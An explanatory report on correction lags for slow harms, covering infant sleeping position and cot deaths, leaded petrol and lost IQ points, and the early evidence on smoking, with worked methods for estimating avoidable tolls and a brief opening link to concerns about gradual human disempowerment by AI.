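# The cumulative toll of slow harms before they were corrected

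## Correction lags and how their losses are counted

A slow harm is damage that builds up over years from a widespread product or practice, with no single event that reveals it. The familiar modern cases are lead in petrol and paint, cigarettes, asbestos, and cars built with little thought for crashes. All four eventually came under some control, but in each case decades passed between the first good evidence and effective action, while the damage continued. How much harm did these delays allow, and is it reassuring that correction eventually came?

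People who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) ask how much damage slow harms did before they were corrected because one of their fears is gradual disempowerment, the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI systems take over the work that gave people that influence. If societies reliably correct slow harms late but with bearable losses, perhaps they can do the same with this one.

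### Where a lag begins and ends

A correction is a change in law, product or behaviour that greatly reduces new damage from a slow harm. The correction lag is the time between good evidence of the harm and its correction. Its length depends on which start and end points are chosen. The start can be the first published warning, the first strong evidence, the point where most experts agree, or the point where a workable remedy exists. The end can be when a government adopts a rule, when the exposure has gone, or when the damage has gone. These choices give twelve possible lags for the same harm, and the longest can easily be several times the shortest.

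It is fairer to measure a correction lag from when there was strong evidence of harm than from the first warning, provided the evidence is judged by what someone at the time could have read and worked out. People mostly remember the early warnings that came true. Many others, about foods, medicines and machines, came to nothing, and a society that acted on every warning would have banned many harmless things.

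### The toll and its avoidable part

The cumulative toll of a harm is all the losses from it, added up over a stated period and population. It is a poor guide to the cost of delay, because it includes people whom the harm reached before anybody could have known, and people whom no realistic policy would have saved. The avoidable toll is the part that earlier action, feasible at the time, would have prevented. To estimate it, one takes the harm in each year as it happened, H(t), subtracts the harm in the same year of an imagined history in which correction came sooner, H*(t), and adds up the differences:

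avoidable toll = Σ [H(t) − H*(t)]

Epidemiologists call the imagined history a counterfactual, and most disputes about such estimates are about this history. Its harm, H*(t), depends on somebody's judgement of what a government could have done, when, and how people would have responded. The actual harm, H(t), comes from death registers and surveys, which also contain errors.

When a harm has latency, a gap between exposure to a hazard and the damage it causes, the sum must include losses well past the date of correction. Suppose that each year of exposure to some dust kills 10,000 people twenty years later, and that a government could ban the dust at the start of year 0 but waits until the start of year 10. Through year 19, the dust kills 10,000 people a year under either ban, because everyone who dies in those years breathed it before year 0. In years 20 to 29, it kills nobody under the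 earlier ban and 10,000 people a year under the later one. The delay therefore causes 100,000 deaths, all of them at least ten years after the later ban.

Even with the prompt ban, 200,000 people die in years 0 to 19. These deaths are committed losses, future harm from past exposure that no later rule can prevent. They also create a political problem, because the death rate does not change for twenty years and the ban looks useless. In practice, latency varies from person to person, so death rates fall gradually, but the pattern is the same. In *The Impact of Smoking on Disease and the Benefits of Smoking Reduction* (2004), the US Surgeon General expected no substantial fall in American smoking deaths for many years unless smokers quit rapidly, because the deaths came mainly from long past exposure.

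### Deaths that statistics assign

For most slow harms, even H(t), the harm that actually happened, is an estimate. Aflatoxin, a mould poison in food, raises the risk of liver cancer, but nobody can identify which cancers it caused. *Methodological Framework for World Health Organization Estimates of the Global Burden* explains that in such cases attribution is possible only statistically. Attributable deaths are those that statisticians assign to a cause by comparing death rates with and without exposure to it.

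The usual tool is a formula that Morton Levin published in 1953, in work on smoking and lung cancer. It gives the attributable fraction, the share of all cases of a disease that would not have occurred without the exposure:

attributable fraction = p(RR − 1) / [1 + p(RR − 1)]

Here p is the share of the population exposed, and RR is the relative risk, the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among everyone else. The numerator is the extra risk that exposure adds across the population, as a multiple of the background risk. The denominator is that extra risk plus the background risk, which equals 1 in these units. With p = 0.4 and RR = 2.5, the numerator is 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6, the denominator is 1.6, and the fraction is 37.5%.

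If 400 of 1,000 people are exposed, and a disease kills 2% of the unexposed and 5% of the exposed, it kills 12 unexposed people and 20 exposed people, 32 in all. Without the exposure, it would have killed 20. The 12 additional deaths are 37.5% of the total. Eight of the 20 exposed people who died would have died anyway, but there is no way to tell which eight.

A cause can account for a larger fraction of deaths from one disease but a larger number from another. Rosen (2013), in *An Intuitive Approach to Understanding the Attributable Fraction of Disease*, applied death rates from a long-running study of British doctors to the male smoking rates of four countries. For Greece, where 64% of men smoked, the attributable fraction formula assigned 89% of lung cancer deaths to smoking and only 28.5% of heart disease deaths. But because heart disease is much more common, smoking accounted for about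 2,470 heart disease deaths a year per million men, compared with 1,370 lung cancer deaths.

Levin's formula is biased when exposed people differ from others in ways that also affect their health. Ferguson, Alvarez and colleagues (2024), in *Bias assessment and correction for Levin's population attributable fraction*, worked through an invented population in which people with high blood pressure also tended to exercise less. The formula attributed 18.4% of disease to blood pressure, slightly below the true 20%. In a second version, where high blood pressure did more damage to inactive people, it gave 31% when the true figure was 38.5%. The formula can also overestimate. The Global Burden of Disease project, a large international effort to assign deaths to their causes, still uses it because the project has to produce figures for countries that may have no records linking individual people's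 exposure to their illness.

The bigger problem in measuring the toll of delay is choosing a baseline for comparison. *The contribution of leading diseases and risk factors to excess losses*, a study of eastern Europe, compares actual exposure with the level that carries the lowest risk, whether or not any existing policy could achieve it. For smoking, the baseline is a country where nobody smokes. Estimating the avoidable toll requires a more achievable baseline. *Societal costs of air pollution-related health hazards* mentions two suitable ones, among others: the lowest exposure that a comparable population has reached, and the exposure that would remain if a country applied every available cost-effective measure.

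*Global, regional, and national comparative risk assessment*, from the Global Burden of Disease project, distinguishes attributable burden, the present disease that different past exposure would have prevented, from avoidable burden, the future disease that a change now could still prevent. The avoidable toll of a delay is the avoidable burden counted from an earlier date, such as the disease a government could still have prevented in 1970. A later paper from the project, *Global burden of 87 risk factors in 204 countries and territories, 1990–2019*, notes that most of this work has estimated attributable burden because forecasting future health is hard, though avoidable burden is arguably more useful to policymakers. Published death counts for slow harms are therefore mostly attributable deaths, and reading them as the toll of delay will usually overstate it.

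### Deaths, life-years, IQ points and money

Deaths are the easiest unit to grasp, but counting them gives the loss of an infant and the loss of an 85-year-old equal weight. Life-years measure how much longer each person could have expected to live. The Surgeon General put American smoking deaths at about 440,200 a year in 1995–99. Excluding adults killed by secondhand smoke, the annual loss was nearly 5.5 million life-years, or 13 to 14 per death. In the same tables, mothers' smoking accounts for about 440 sudden infant deaths a year, at roughly 75 life-years each, so each counts more than five times as much as the average smoking death. Disability-adjusted life-years also include time spent ill or disabled.

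IQ points are a suitable measure for a harm such as lead exposure, which lowers the IQ of many people slightly. A two-point loss is too small to notice in any one child, but across fifty million children it adds up to a hundred million points. That total is hard to interpret until someone converts it into lost earnings or the number of children below some IQ threshold.

Analysts can add different kinds of losses together by converting them to money, but this treats some losses unfairly. Economists usually discount future losses, and at 3% a year a death twenty years from now counts for about 55% of a death today. A slow harm therefore looks smaller just because its effects come later. Totals based on medical bills and lost wages also give little weight to retired people, though people who die from diseases with long latency are often retired.

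### A delay measured: infant sleeping position

Few researchers have tried to measure the harm from a delayed correction directly. One team that did studied the position in which infants are put to sleep. Sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS, or cot death) is the sudden death of a child under one year old that remains unexplained after a full investigation. From the mid-1950s many childcare books wrongly advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, and infants died as a result. Benjamin Spock's *Baby and Child Care* recommended the back in 1955 and the front in 1956. Spock explained two years later that a baby on its back might choke on vomit and might flatten one side of its head.

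The case is an unusually clean test of delay. The remedy was free, no industry profited from babies sleeping on their fronts, and the harm had no long latency, so changing the advice could save lives within weeks.

Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues (2005), in *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome*, recorded the advice in 83 books and pamphlets on infant care from 1940 to 2002. They also collected 40 studies that compared infants who had died with healthy infants from the same community. They combined these studies in order of publication, recalculating the result after each one, to find when the danger first became statistically clear. Their measure was the odds ratio, which for an event as rare as cot death is close to the relative risk.

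By 1970, two studies gave a pooled odds ratio for sudden infant death of 2.93 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 7.47) for babies sleeping on their front rather than their back. The comparison of front sleeping with all other positions became statistically significant only in 1986, when five studies gave a pooled odds ratio of 3.00 (1.69 to 5.31). Some books still recommended front sleeping until 1988. Gilbert and colleagues concluded that if researchers had reviewed the evidence systematically from 1970 on, more than 10,000 babies who died in the UK might have lived, as might at least 50,000 across Europe, Australasia and the United States.

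The British government launched its "Back to Sleep" campaign at the end of 1991. *Sleeping Position* (2026), a research summary from the British charity the Lullaby Trust, traces the warnings back to 1944, which makes the lag about 47 years.

| Start of the lag | What happened | Years until the 1991 campaign |
|---|---|---|
| 1944 | A New York study reports that about two-thirds of the infants lay face down | 47 |
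| 1965 | A UK study finds that infants who died were less likely to have lain on their backs | 26 |
| 1970 | Pooled results show a higher risk on the front than on the back | 21 |
| 1986 | Pooled results show a higher risk on the front than in all other positions | 5 |
| 1988 | A researcher publishes the first overview of the studies | 3 |

The 1944 warning led to a short health campaign against front sleeping. In 1945 a paediatrician named Woolley covered babies' faces with layers of blankets and with a rubber sheet, and found that only the rubber sheet lowered the oxygen in the air they breathed. He also objected that talk of suffocation made parents feel guilty. The campaigners had given the right advice but a doubtful explanation for it, and people abandoned the advice when the explanation lost favour.

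Nobody in 1970 could have known the risk in quite the way that the pooled figure suggests. One of the two studies, of deaths in London, did not publish its breakdown by sleeping position (front, side or back) until 1972, and then only as a histogram, so Gilbert and colleagues had to get the numbers from its author. Their confidence interval for 1970 also uses the variation among all the later studies, which was unknown at the time, though this may well have widened the interval, which would not help their case. The two studies covered 246 deaths between them. Peter Froggatt, who ran the other one, in Northern Ireland, doubted his finding because it held for the infants' usual position but not for the position in which parents found them. Officials could not see a trend either. In May 1972 a minister told the British Parliament that central figures on the number of cot deaths were not available,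 because doctors filled in death certificates differently (Hansard 1972).

By 1972, a careful reviewer had grounds for suspicion and for a larger study, but probably not for a national campaign. Gilbert and colleagues argue that even if the evidence fell short, a review should have prompted other researchers to publish sooner. That criticism is more damaging, and it seems right. Nobody published a study of the question between 1970 and 1986, although several investigators were collecting the data.

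The popularity of the advice also helped to hide the harm. Better-off families, whose babies were at lower risk for other reasons, were more likely to follow the books. While the books recommended front sleeping, these babies' lower risk partly masked the danger of the position. Once the advice reversed, the same tendency exaggerated the danger. The pooled odds ratio for front against back sleeping was 2.95 in studies from before the change and 6.91 in those from after it. Gilbert and colleagues call this bias the "healthy adopter" effect and warn that it could completely hide the harm from a weaker hazard.

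The British death toll rests on a calculation that its source paper describes as crude. In the year after the campaign, the cot death rate was 0.6 per 1,000 births, excluding deaths in the first month of life. The calculation assumes that better advice would have kept the rate at that level from 1974, when doctors began to use SIDS routinely as a cause of death, until 1991. Deaths above that level count as excess, which gives a total of 11,000 in England and Wales, or nearly 12 a week.

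Levin's formula provides a rough check. In the English county of Avon in 1987–89, 58% of healthy infants in one of the 40 studies slept on their fronts. If that tripled the risk, the formula assigns 54% of cot deaths to front sleeping, and after campaigns in numerous countries SIDS did fall by 50 to 70%. So for the late 1980s the estimate holds up well. It is shakier for the 1970s. In a British study of 1976–79 only 25% of healthy infants slept on their fronts, which at the same risk would explain a third of the deaths, yet the calculation blames bad advice for everything above 0.6 per 1,000. (If the healthy adopter effect hid part of the true risk, both shares should be higher.)

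Other things changed too. Müller-Nordhorn, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *International time trends in sudden unexpected infant death, 1969–2012*, point out that smoking declined and that whooping cough vaccination, which studies link to a lower risk of SIDS, slumped in the UK and elsewhere and recovered only around 1990. Müller-Nordhorn et al. (2015) attribute the 1970s rise in SIDS mostly to a change in how doctors coded deaths. Gilbert and colleagues disagree, citing 1990s research that found a real increase. If the rise was mostly due to coding, many of these deaths were happening under another name before front sleeping spread, and front sleeping cannot have caused them.

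It is much more certain that front sleeping kills babies than how many it has killed. *Effect of sleep position in term healthy newborns* (Priyadarshi, Balachander and Sankar, 2022) found that back sleeping roughly halved the odds of SIDS, but rated the evidence as of low to very low certainty because it comes from observational studies. Still, the timing of changes in SIDS deaths is hard to explain otherwise. Jean Robinson, research officer of the campaign group AIMS, recounts that Dutch mothers stopped putting babies to sleep on their backs after two paediatricians promoted the front position at a congress in 1971. The Dutch rate tripled by 1986, then fell by 40% after a campaign in 1987. In Australia, SIDS deaths fell from 522 in 1985 to 73 in 2003, according to the NHMRC's *SIDS impact case study*. In East Germany, where front sleeping was less common, the SIDS rate never rose as high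 as in West Germany. The highest rates that Müller-Nordhorn and colleagues report are 0.74 per 1,000 births in the East and 1.70 in the West, though the two states coded deaths differently. The East German figure also suggests that an industrial country could have achieved a rate near 0.6 at the time, which makes the British counterfactual more plausible.

The remaining assumption is that advice and behaviour would have changed at once. Evidence from Avon suggests that behaviour, at least, could change quickly. In *The accidental epidemiologist*, the paediatrician Peter Fleming (2018) recalls that his team told local health workers and families about its results at small meetings in the summer and early autumn of 1989. By late autumn the team could not find any babies who regularly slept on their fronts, and by July 1990 local cot deaths had fallen by more than half.

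Institutions moved more slowly. Sceptical reviewers held up Fleming's paper for more than a year, and its publication brought accusations of irresponsibility. The national campaign began over two and a half years after Fleming first presented a nearly tenfold risk at a conference, and only after the television presenter Anne Diamond, whose son had died in July 1991, pressed the government for one. The counterfactual assumes that Britain in the early 1970s would have acted on two small studies within four years.

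Spread evenly, 11,000 deaths over 18 years come to about 600 a year. If a review in the early 1970s had only prompted better studies, and the advice had changed in 1980, the avoidable toll would be a little over 7,000. Counting from 1986, it would be under 4,000 at that even rate, or somewhat more because the death rate peaked in the mid-1980s. These are still heavy losses, given that the remedy was free. At 75 years of life lost per infant, 4,000 deaths amount to 300,000 years.

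The figure of 50,000 deserves less weight. Gilbert and colleagues give no calculation for it, and they describe it in one place as covering Europe and in another as covering the rest of Europe, so it is unclear whether it includes the British deaths. They put the largest number of excess deaths in the United States, where front sleeping was more common for longer than anywhere else. But American parents switched more slowly than those in Avon, who did so within a season. Müller-Nordhorn and colleagues cite a national survey in which back sleeping rose from 17% in 1993 to 72% in 2007. The assumption that parents would respond immediately is therefore weakest in the country that contributes most to the total.

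## IQ points lost to lead

Lead lowered the IQ of nearly every American child born between the early 1950s and 1980 by a few points, whereas advice to put babies to sleep on their fronts killed perhaps one or two in every thousand and left the others unharmed. Estimating the total loss from lead takes a long chain of calculation. The best-known estimate, from *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022), is that Americans alive in 2015 had lost 824 million IQ points. How much of that loss was due to delay depends on when people could have known about the harm.

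### Leaded petrol from first sale to ban

In December 1921, engineers at General Motors discovered that a small amount of tetraethyl lead, a liquid lead compound, stopped engine knock, the uneven burning of fuel that limits an engine's power. Lead was already well known as a poison among people who worked with it, and the government received a warning before leaded gasoline went on sale. The table draws on *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985), *How a Classic Occupational Disease Became an International Public Health Disaster* (Kovarik, 2005), and official announcements.

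| Date | Event in the United States |
|---|---|
| October 1922 | A chemist warns the Public Health Service of "a serious menace to the public health" |
| February 1923 | Leaded petrol goes on sale |
| October 1924 | Workers die of lead poisoning at a New Jersey refinery, and New York City bans sales |
| May 1925 | The manufacturer suspends sales after a national conference |
| January 1926 | An expert committee finds no good grounds for a ban but asks for longer studies |
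| 1965 | The geochemist Clair Patterson reports that northern air holds 1,000 times its natural amount of lead |
| November 1973 | The government orders refiners to cut lead in stages |
| March 1979 | A study finds lower IQ in children with high lead levels but no diagnosed poisoning |
| January 1986 | The limit falls to 0.1 grams per gallon, from 1.1 grams a year earlier |
| January 1996 | A ban on leaded petrol for road vehicles takes effect |

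The critics of 1925 had strong evidence that concentrated tetraethyl lead killed people who made it. Rosner and Markowitz count five dead and 35 severely ill among the 49 workers at the New Jersey plant (Kovarik puts the dead at seven). The critics had much less evidence that diluted lead in exhaust harmed the public, because nobody had tested that properly. The expert committee took seven months and examined 252 people, mostly drivers, garage hands and factory workers. The drivers exposed to leaded petrol had used it for two years. The committee warned that longer experience might reveal chronic disease "of a less obvious character", and it urged Congress to fund further research.

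For about forty years, the leaded petrol industry paid for most of the research on its own product, and its chief scientist defended the product. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes a speech of April 1925 in which Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government recognised the danger.

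Good evidence that lead harms children without symptoms came in the 1970s. At the time, American health officials set their threshold for concern at 60 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood (µg/dL), about the level at which stomach pain and clumsiness appear, according to *Lead exposure and the 2010 achievement test scores of children*. *Neuropsychological dysfunction in children with chronic low-level lead absorption* (1975) compared two groups of children living near a smelter. The 46 children who averaged 48 µg/dL had no symptoms but scored lower on the non-verbal part of an IQ test than 78 similar children who averaged 27 µg/dL.

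Four years later the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman and his colleagues published *Deficits in psychologic and classroom performance of children* (1979). They measured lead in teeth, which keep a record of past exposure, and found that 58 children with high levels had lower IQs than 100 children with low levels. None of the 39 other variables they studied could explain the gap. *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures* identifies this study as the first convincing evidence of IQ loss at fairly low exposure. In 1990 a meta-analysis, which statistically pooled the results of twelve later studies, confirmed the finding.

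The 1996 ban came 73 years after the first warning, but the 1986 limit came only seven years after Needleman's study. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 1996) reported that leaded fuel made up only 0.6% of petrol sales by 1995, so the ban itself changed little. The first limits came before the strong evidence. Bridbord and Hanson (2009), in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*, recall drafting them as new EPA employees, with few published studies to rely on and opposition from many public health scientists. An appeals court threw out the limits in 1974, but the full court restored them in 1976, holding that the law did not require proof of actual harm.

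Luck also helped get lead out of petrol. Carmakers were fitting catalytic converters to meet new smog rules, and lead ruins the converters, so new cars needed unleaded petrol regardless of lead's effect on children. EPA (1973) estimated the cost to the oil industry at up to $75 million, less than a tenth of a cent per gallon.

The seven-year figure understates the delay, because society took so long to look for evidence. The strong evidence arrived only in 1979, largely because no independent body had done the research that the committee asked for in 1926. The country also had substitutes for lead. Kovarik shows from company memos that General Motors and its partners knew in the 1920s that alcohol and benzene blends also prevented knock, yet told the 1925 conference that no alternative existed.

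### How the 824 million estimate works

McFarland and colleagues began with a national health survey that measured blood lead levels in 11,616 young children between 1976 and 2016. For each year, they calculated the share of children in each of seven bands, from under 5 µg/dL to 30 and above. They filled gaps in the survey by linear interpolation between the years on either side.

No national blood tests exist for 1940 to 1975, so the team inferred those levels from petrol. For each band, they fitted a curve that related the share of children in it to the amount of leaded petrol Americans used in each year from 1976 to 1993. They then put earlier years' petrol use into the same equation. For the lowest band it reads:

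share of children under 5 µg/dL = 0.87 − 7.94 × 10⁻⁶ L + 1.77 × 10⁻¹¹ L²

Here L is the year's consumption, apparently in tons of lead. The equation gives the share of children with blood lead below 5 µg/dL as 25% at 100,000 tons and zero at 200,000 tons, roughly the level of the early 1970s. With no leaded petrol the share is 87%, so about one child in eight would still have been above 5 µg/dL because of paint, pipes and other sources. The curve accounts for 93% of the year-to-year variation in the share (R² = 0.93).

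To estimate the total IQ loss, McFarland and colleagues took the loss for each band of lead exposure from an earlier pooled study of children in several countries. The losses rose to 7.4 points in the highest band. The researchers multiplied each loss by the number of people in the band and added up the results. The total was 824,097,690 points, an average of 2.6 for each of the country's 318 million people.

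People born between 1966 and 1970 lost the most, an average of 5.9 points each. There were 20.8 million of them in 2015, so together they lost about 123 million points, or 15% of the total. The five-year groups on either side lost an average of 4.8 and 5.7 points per person. Together, the three groups made up a fifth of the population and lost 346 million points, or 42% of the total.

The R² of 0.93 overstates how well the data support the curve. It describes 18 yearly values, but seven of them (1981 to 1987) are interpolated, and the last six come from only two measurements. That leaves about seven separate readings, all from a period when petrol lead and blood lead were both falling. Almost any two quantities that fall steadily together will show a high R². The study's results depend heavily on this curve, because 116 million of the 170 million people it places above 5 µg/dL as children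 were born before 1976.

Still, there is reason to think the curve is roughly right. McFarland and colleagues cite a comparison across countries in which blood lead rose with petrol lead by about as much as it later fell. Direct tests by American screening programmes in 1972–75, just before the national survey, found 11% of children above 40 µg/dL, according to *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*. The curve implies that only about 7% of children born in 1971–75 were above 30 µg/dL. The two figures are not really comparable, because screeners probably went where they expected to find poisoned children, but they don't suggest that the curve is too high.

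### What the total counts

The total covers lead from every source, because a blood test doesn't show whether the lead came from petrol or paint. Many accounts overlook this, including *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide*, a 2026 paper that attributes all 824 million points to leaded petrol. Leaded petrol was the largest source from the 1940s to the late 1980s, so the error is not enormous, but some of the loss would have occurred even if leaded petrol had been banned in 1926.

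The estimate also covers only people alive in 2015, though Duke Today's *20th Century Lead Exposure Damaged American Mental Health* (2024) describes the points as taken from the population "over the past century". The total excludes an American born in 1945 who died in 2010, for example, and everyone born before 1940, so the full historical loss must be larger.

McFarland and colleagues project that the total will fall to 709 million IQ points by 2030 because people with higher childhood exposure will die, not because anyone will recover. By then, about 21 million fewer living people will have had blood lead levels above 5 µg/dL in childhood, and 69 million more will have had lower levels, mostly because of new births. These population changes will also reduce the average loss from 2.6 to 2.0 points. Because the total counts only the living, it will eventually reach almost zero even if no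 one ever regains a point. They note that the deficits largely persist through life and sometimes worsen.

The figure of 824 million points measures losses against almost no exposure, as most estimates of attributable deaths do, so it is not the avoidable toll. The avoidable toll depends even more on the start date chosen. The next table shows roughly how many of the 824 million points belong to people born after a given date, and so how many would have been saved if lead had vanished on that date. Its figures are rough because the study gives average losses for only three of its birth groups. For the others, the remaining 478 million points are spread evenly over the remaining 108 million people who had more than 5 µg/dL.

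| Lead vanishes at the start of | What had happened by then | IQ points saved | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | The 1926 committee had asked for long-term studies | 824 million | 100% |
| 1956 | A 1943 report had described behaviour problems in 20 lead-poisoned children | about 680 million | 82% |
| 1966 | Patterson had published his warning | about 480 million | 58% |
| 1976 | The first limits were in dispute in court | about 240 million | 29% |
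| 1981 | Needleman's study was two years old | about 150 million | 18% |
| 1986 | The limit of 0.1 grams took effect | about 80 million | 10% |

This calculation assumes that people in the lowest band lost nothing, which the study's figures nearly require. If each of the 69 million people who will join the band by 2030 had lost one point, the total could not fall by 115 million. The later rows are probably too high, because exposed children born in the 1980s and 1990s mostly had lower levels than those born before them. Lead also lingers in soil and old paint, so no law could have eliminated it. But the table omits toddlers already born at each date, who would have benefited somewhat.

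Counted from Needleman's study, the avoidable toll is at most about 150 million points, less than a fifth of the 824 million total. That start date seems too late. A government that had paid for the research its own committee requested could well have had an answer by the 1950s, and cheap substitutes were available throughout. If so, most of petrol's contribution to the total was avoidable. However, nobody can say exactly how long the research would have taken, and small IQ differences were harder to study in 1935 than in 1975.

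### How many IQ points does lead cost?

Every figure so far depends on the conversion from blood lead to IQ. McFarland and colleagues took their conversion from a 2005 analysis by Bruce Lanphear and others, who pooled seven studies that followed children as they grew up. In those data, the damage per microgram falls as exposure rises.

That analysis has been very influential, but it has known faults. In *Quantifying uncertainty*, Sell, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) list several that critics have raised, including an error in converting one group of children's blood lead levels and the use of non-verbal IQ where full IQ was needed. They therefore ran a new meta-analysis of twelve studies published since 2005 and found a loss of 2.45 IQ points for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of blood lead (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 3.82).

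Expected IQ falls by 2.45 points for each one-unit rise in the natural logarithm of blood lead, or about 1.7 points for each doubling. A child with 20 µg/dL, a fairly typical level for the late 1960s, has ten times the blood lead of a child with 2 µg/dL. The natural logarithm of 10 is 2.3, so the expected loss is 2.3 × 2.45, or about 5.6 points. McFarland and colleagues give a similar figure, 5.9 points, for people born in 1966–70, so correcting the old faults does not seem to change the estimate much.

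However, the interval for the slope is wide, from 1.08 to 3.82. If the national total moved in proportion to the slope, it could be anywhere from about 360 million to 1.3 billion points. McFarland and colleagues give margins of error for their head counts but not for their IQ total, which they print to the last digit even though it cannot be that precise.

The results of the twelve studies also vary more than chance would explain. Sell and colleagues attribute 85% of the variation to real differences between studies. They estimate that the true effect in a new setting could lie anywhere from a loss of 6.5 points per unit to a gain of 1.5. This wide range makes it risky to apply the average to a particular country or decade, but it does not mean that lead might make children cleverer.

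Confounding is the oldest objection. Poor families had more lead in their homes and streets, and their children faced other disadvantages that also lower test scores. Researchers can adjust statistically only for the disadvantages they have measured. *The Effects of the Flint water crisis on the educational outcomes* acknowledges that much of the research is correlational and may suffer from this problem. It also cites better evidence from studies of programmes that inspected homes for lead paint. The programmes' rules changed some children's exposure for reasons unrelated to family background, and the studies still found harm.

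The Center for Global Development's *New Data on Causal Effects of Lead on Learning in Developing Countries* adds that lead has a clear biological mechanism, that it harms animals in controlled experiments, and that adjusting for family circumstances changes the estimates little. Together, these findings make it very unlikely that confounding explains the whole association. Confounding could still explain part of it, and most of these studies would look much the same if the estimated slope were a third too steep.

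Publication bias could push in the same direction, since journals are more likely to print a study that finds harm than one that finds nothing. *Sex difference of pre- and post-natal exposure to six developmental neurotoxicants* found possible signs of it in studies of girls exposed after birth. In the same analysis, leaving out a single study could move the pooled effect for girls from a clear loss to roughly zero. For boys, the largest estimated loss was about twice the smallest, depending on which study was left out.

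In *How Much Would Reducing Lead Exposure Improve Children's Learning* (2023), Crawfurd, Todd and colleagues corrected for both problems as far as their data allowed, but stressed that all the estimates they pooled were non-experimental. Their final estimate was a loss of 0.12 standard deviations of learning per log unit, or 1.8 points on a scale where one standard deviation is 15 points, as for IQ. That is about a quarter less than Sell and colleagues found. School learning and IQ are different things, but if the lower slope applied to IQ, the American total would be about 600 million IQ points.

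Any total of lost IQ points, including the 824 million, also depends partly on the blood lead level chosen as the baseline. On a logarithmic curve, the estimated loss grows without limit as the baseline approaches zero. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* puts the blood lead of pre-industrial people at 0.016 µg/dL. Taken literally, the new slope implies that a child with 1 µg/dL today has lost 10 points compared with them, which is hard to believe. No study has tested modern children at such low levels, and the curve must flatten somewhere.

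The finding that lead lowered the intelligence of American children is about as certain as any in this field. The size of the loss is uncertain by a factor of about two in either direction, but under any plausible estimate of how much IQ falls as blood lead rises, children born from the mid-1960s to the mid-1970s lost the most.

### Mental illness

McFarland, Reuben and Hauer later applied their method to mental health in *Contribution of childhood lead exposure to psychopathology in the US population* (2025, first published online in December 2024). They used the same reconstructed blood lead levels but replaced the IQ slope with published associations between childhood lead exposure and psychiatric symptoms. They estimated that by 2015 lead had added 602 million points to the population's total on a scale of general liability to mental disorder, which, like an IQ scale, has an average of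 100 and a standard deviation of 15. This averages 1.9 points per person, or 0.13 standard deviations, which they translate into 151 million additional mental disorders across the population.

Duke Today turned this into 151 million Americans who had lost some well-being. The study counts disorders, though, and one person can have several.

This estimate is considerably less reliable than the IQ figure. It holds only if the associations are causal, and the evidence for that is weaker. *Association of Childhood Lead Exposure With Adult Personality Traits* followed 579 New Zealanders whose blood had been tested at age 11. Each additional 5 µg/dL of lead was associated with a score 1.49 points higher on a similar scale at age 38, but the confidence interval ran from 0.22 to 2.77. In a comparison of people above and below 10 µg/dL, adjusted for family background, the interval just included zero.

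The results are also hard to reconcile. Overall liability rises by 0.13 standard deviations, while symptoms of anxiety and depression rise by 0.64, which would be an extraordinary shift for a whole nation. Lead probably did some psychiatric damage, but nobody has measured it well yet.

### Lead exposure today

Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, used up its supply in July 2021 (*Leaded Gasoline Finally Banned Worldwide After Last Country Uses Up Its Supply*, The Drive, 2021). Some aircraft and racing cars still burn leaded fuel. Lead continues to do damage, at a lower level, even in countries that corrected the problem long ago. Sell and colleagues cite an estimate that the European Union lost 3.4 million disability-adjusted life-years to lead in 2023.

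Most of the harm is now in poorer countries, where the lead comes from other sources, notably the careless recycling of car batteries. McFarland and colleagues quote a United Nations estimate that 800 million children worldwide have high exposure. About half of all children in low-income countries have elevated blood lead, according to Crawfurd and colleagues, and their estimate of lead's effect on learning implies that it accounts for more than a fifth of the gap in learning between rich and poor countries. The world's children may now be losing IQ points faster than American children ever did. In a 2023 paper in *The Lancet Planetary Health*, Bjorn Larsen and Ernesto Sánchez-Triana estimated that children under five lost 765 million points in 2019 alone, nearly as many as all living Americans have lost in total.

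Lead also kills adults, mainly through heart disease and stroke, but estimates of the number of deaths vary widely. The Global Burden of Disease project attributed about 0.9 million deaths to lead in 2019. Larsen and Sánchez-Triana put heart and stroke deaths for the same year at 5.5 million, largely because they counted damage to the heart and arteries beyond the effects of raised blood pressure. *Global burden of cardiovascular disease attributable to lead exposure*, a 2026 study based on newer data from the project, also says that the burden is substantially higher than people once thought. The 5.5 million figure relies more heavily on studies that cannot fully separate the effects of lead from those of smoking and poverty. The sixfold gap between the estimates shows how little anyone has measured exposure in the places where it is now worst.

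Removing this lead would help the next generation of children, though by less than one might expect from the totals. Crawfurd and colleagues estimate that targeted programmes for highly exposed groups would raise learning by about 0.1 standard deviations, or 1.5 IQ points, and that broader public health campaigns would raise it by less than half that.

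## Smoking deaths after the link to cancer was known

Cigarettes killed more than 20 million Americans in the fifty years after January 1964, when the first Surgeon General's report on smoking appeared. Only some of those deaths were avoidable, and how many depends partly on when one considers the danger to have been known.

### Three dates for "known"

Two American surgeons, Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey, linked smoking to lung cancer as early as 1939, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. The evidence became hard to ignore in 1950, when researchers published five case-control studies, which compare the past habits of people who have a disease with those of people who don't. All five found a strong association between smoking and lung cancer, according to Alberg, Shopland and Cummings (2014) in *The 2014 Surgeon General's Report*. Richard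 Doll, who worked on the British study, had expected the tarring of roads to be the cause.

The case-control method was new to chronic disease, and critics doubted it because sick people may remember their habits differently from healthy ones. Better evidence came in 1953 and 1954. Experimenters produced tumours in mice by painting tobacco tar on their skin, and the first results from cohort studies, which record people's habits and then track who dies, agreed with the case-control studies. In 1956 the statistician Jerome Cornfield pooled 14 case-control studies and got an odds ratio of 7.5. Confounding was unlikely to explain so large a ratio, because a hidden factor would have to be about as strongly tied to lung cancer as smoking was, and nobody had found one that came close.

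Between 1957 and 1962, four expert groups in Britain and the United States reviewed the evidence and concluded that smoking causes lung cancer. The Surgeon General's committee reached the same conclusion in 1964, after weighing 29 case-control studies and seven cohort studies. Two of its ten members were heavy smokers, and the tobacco industry had recommended two.

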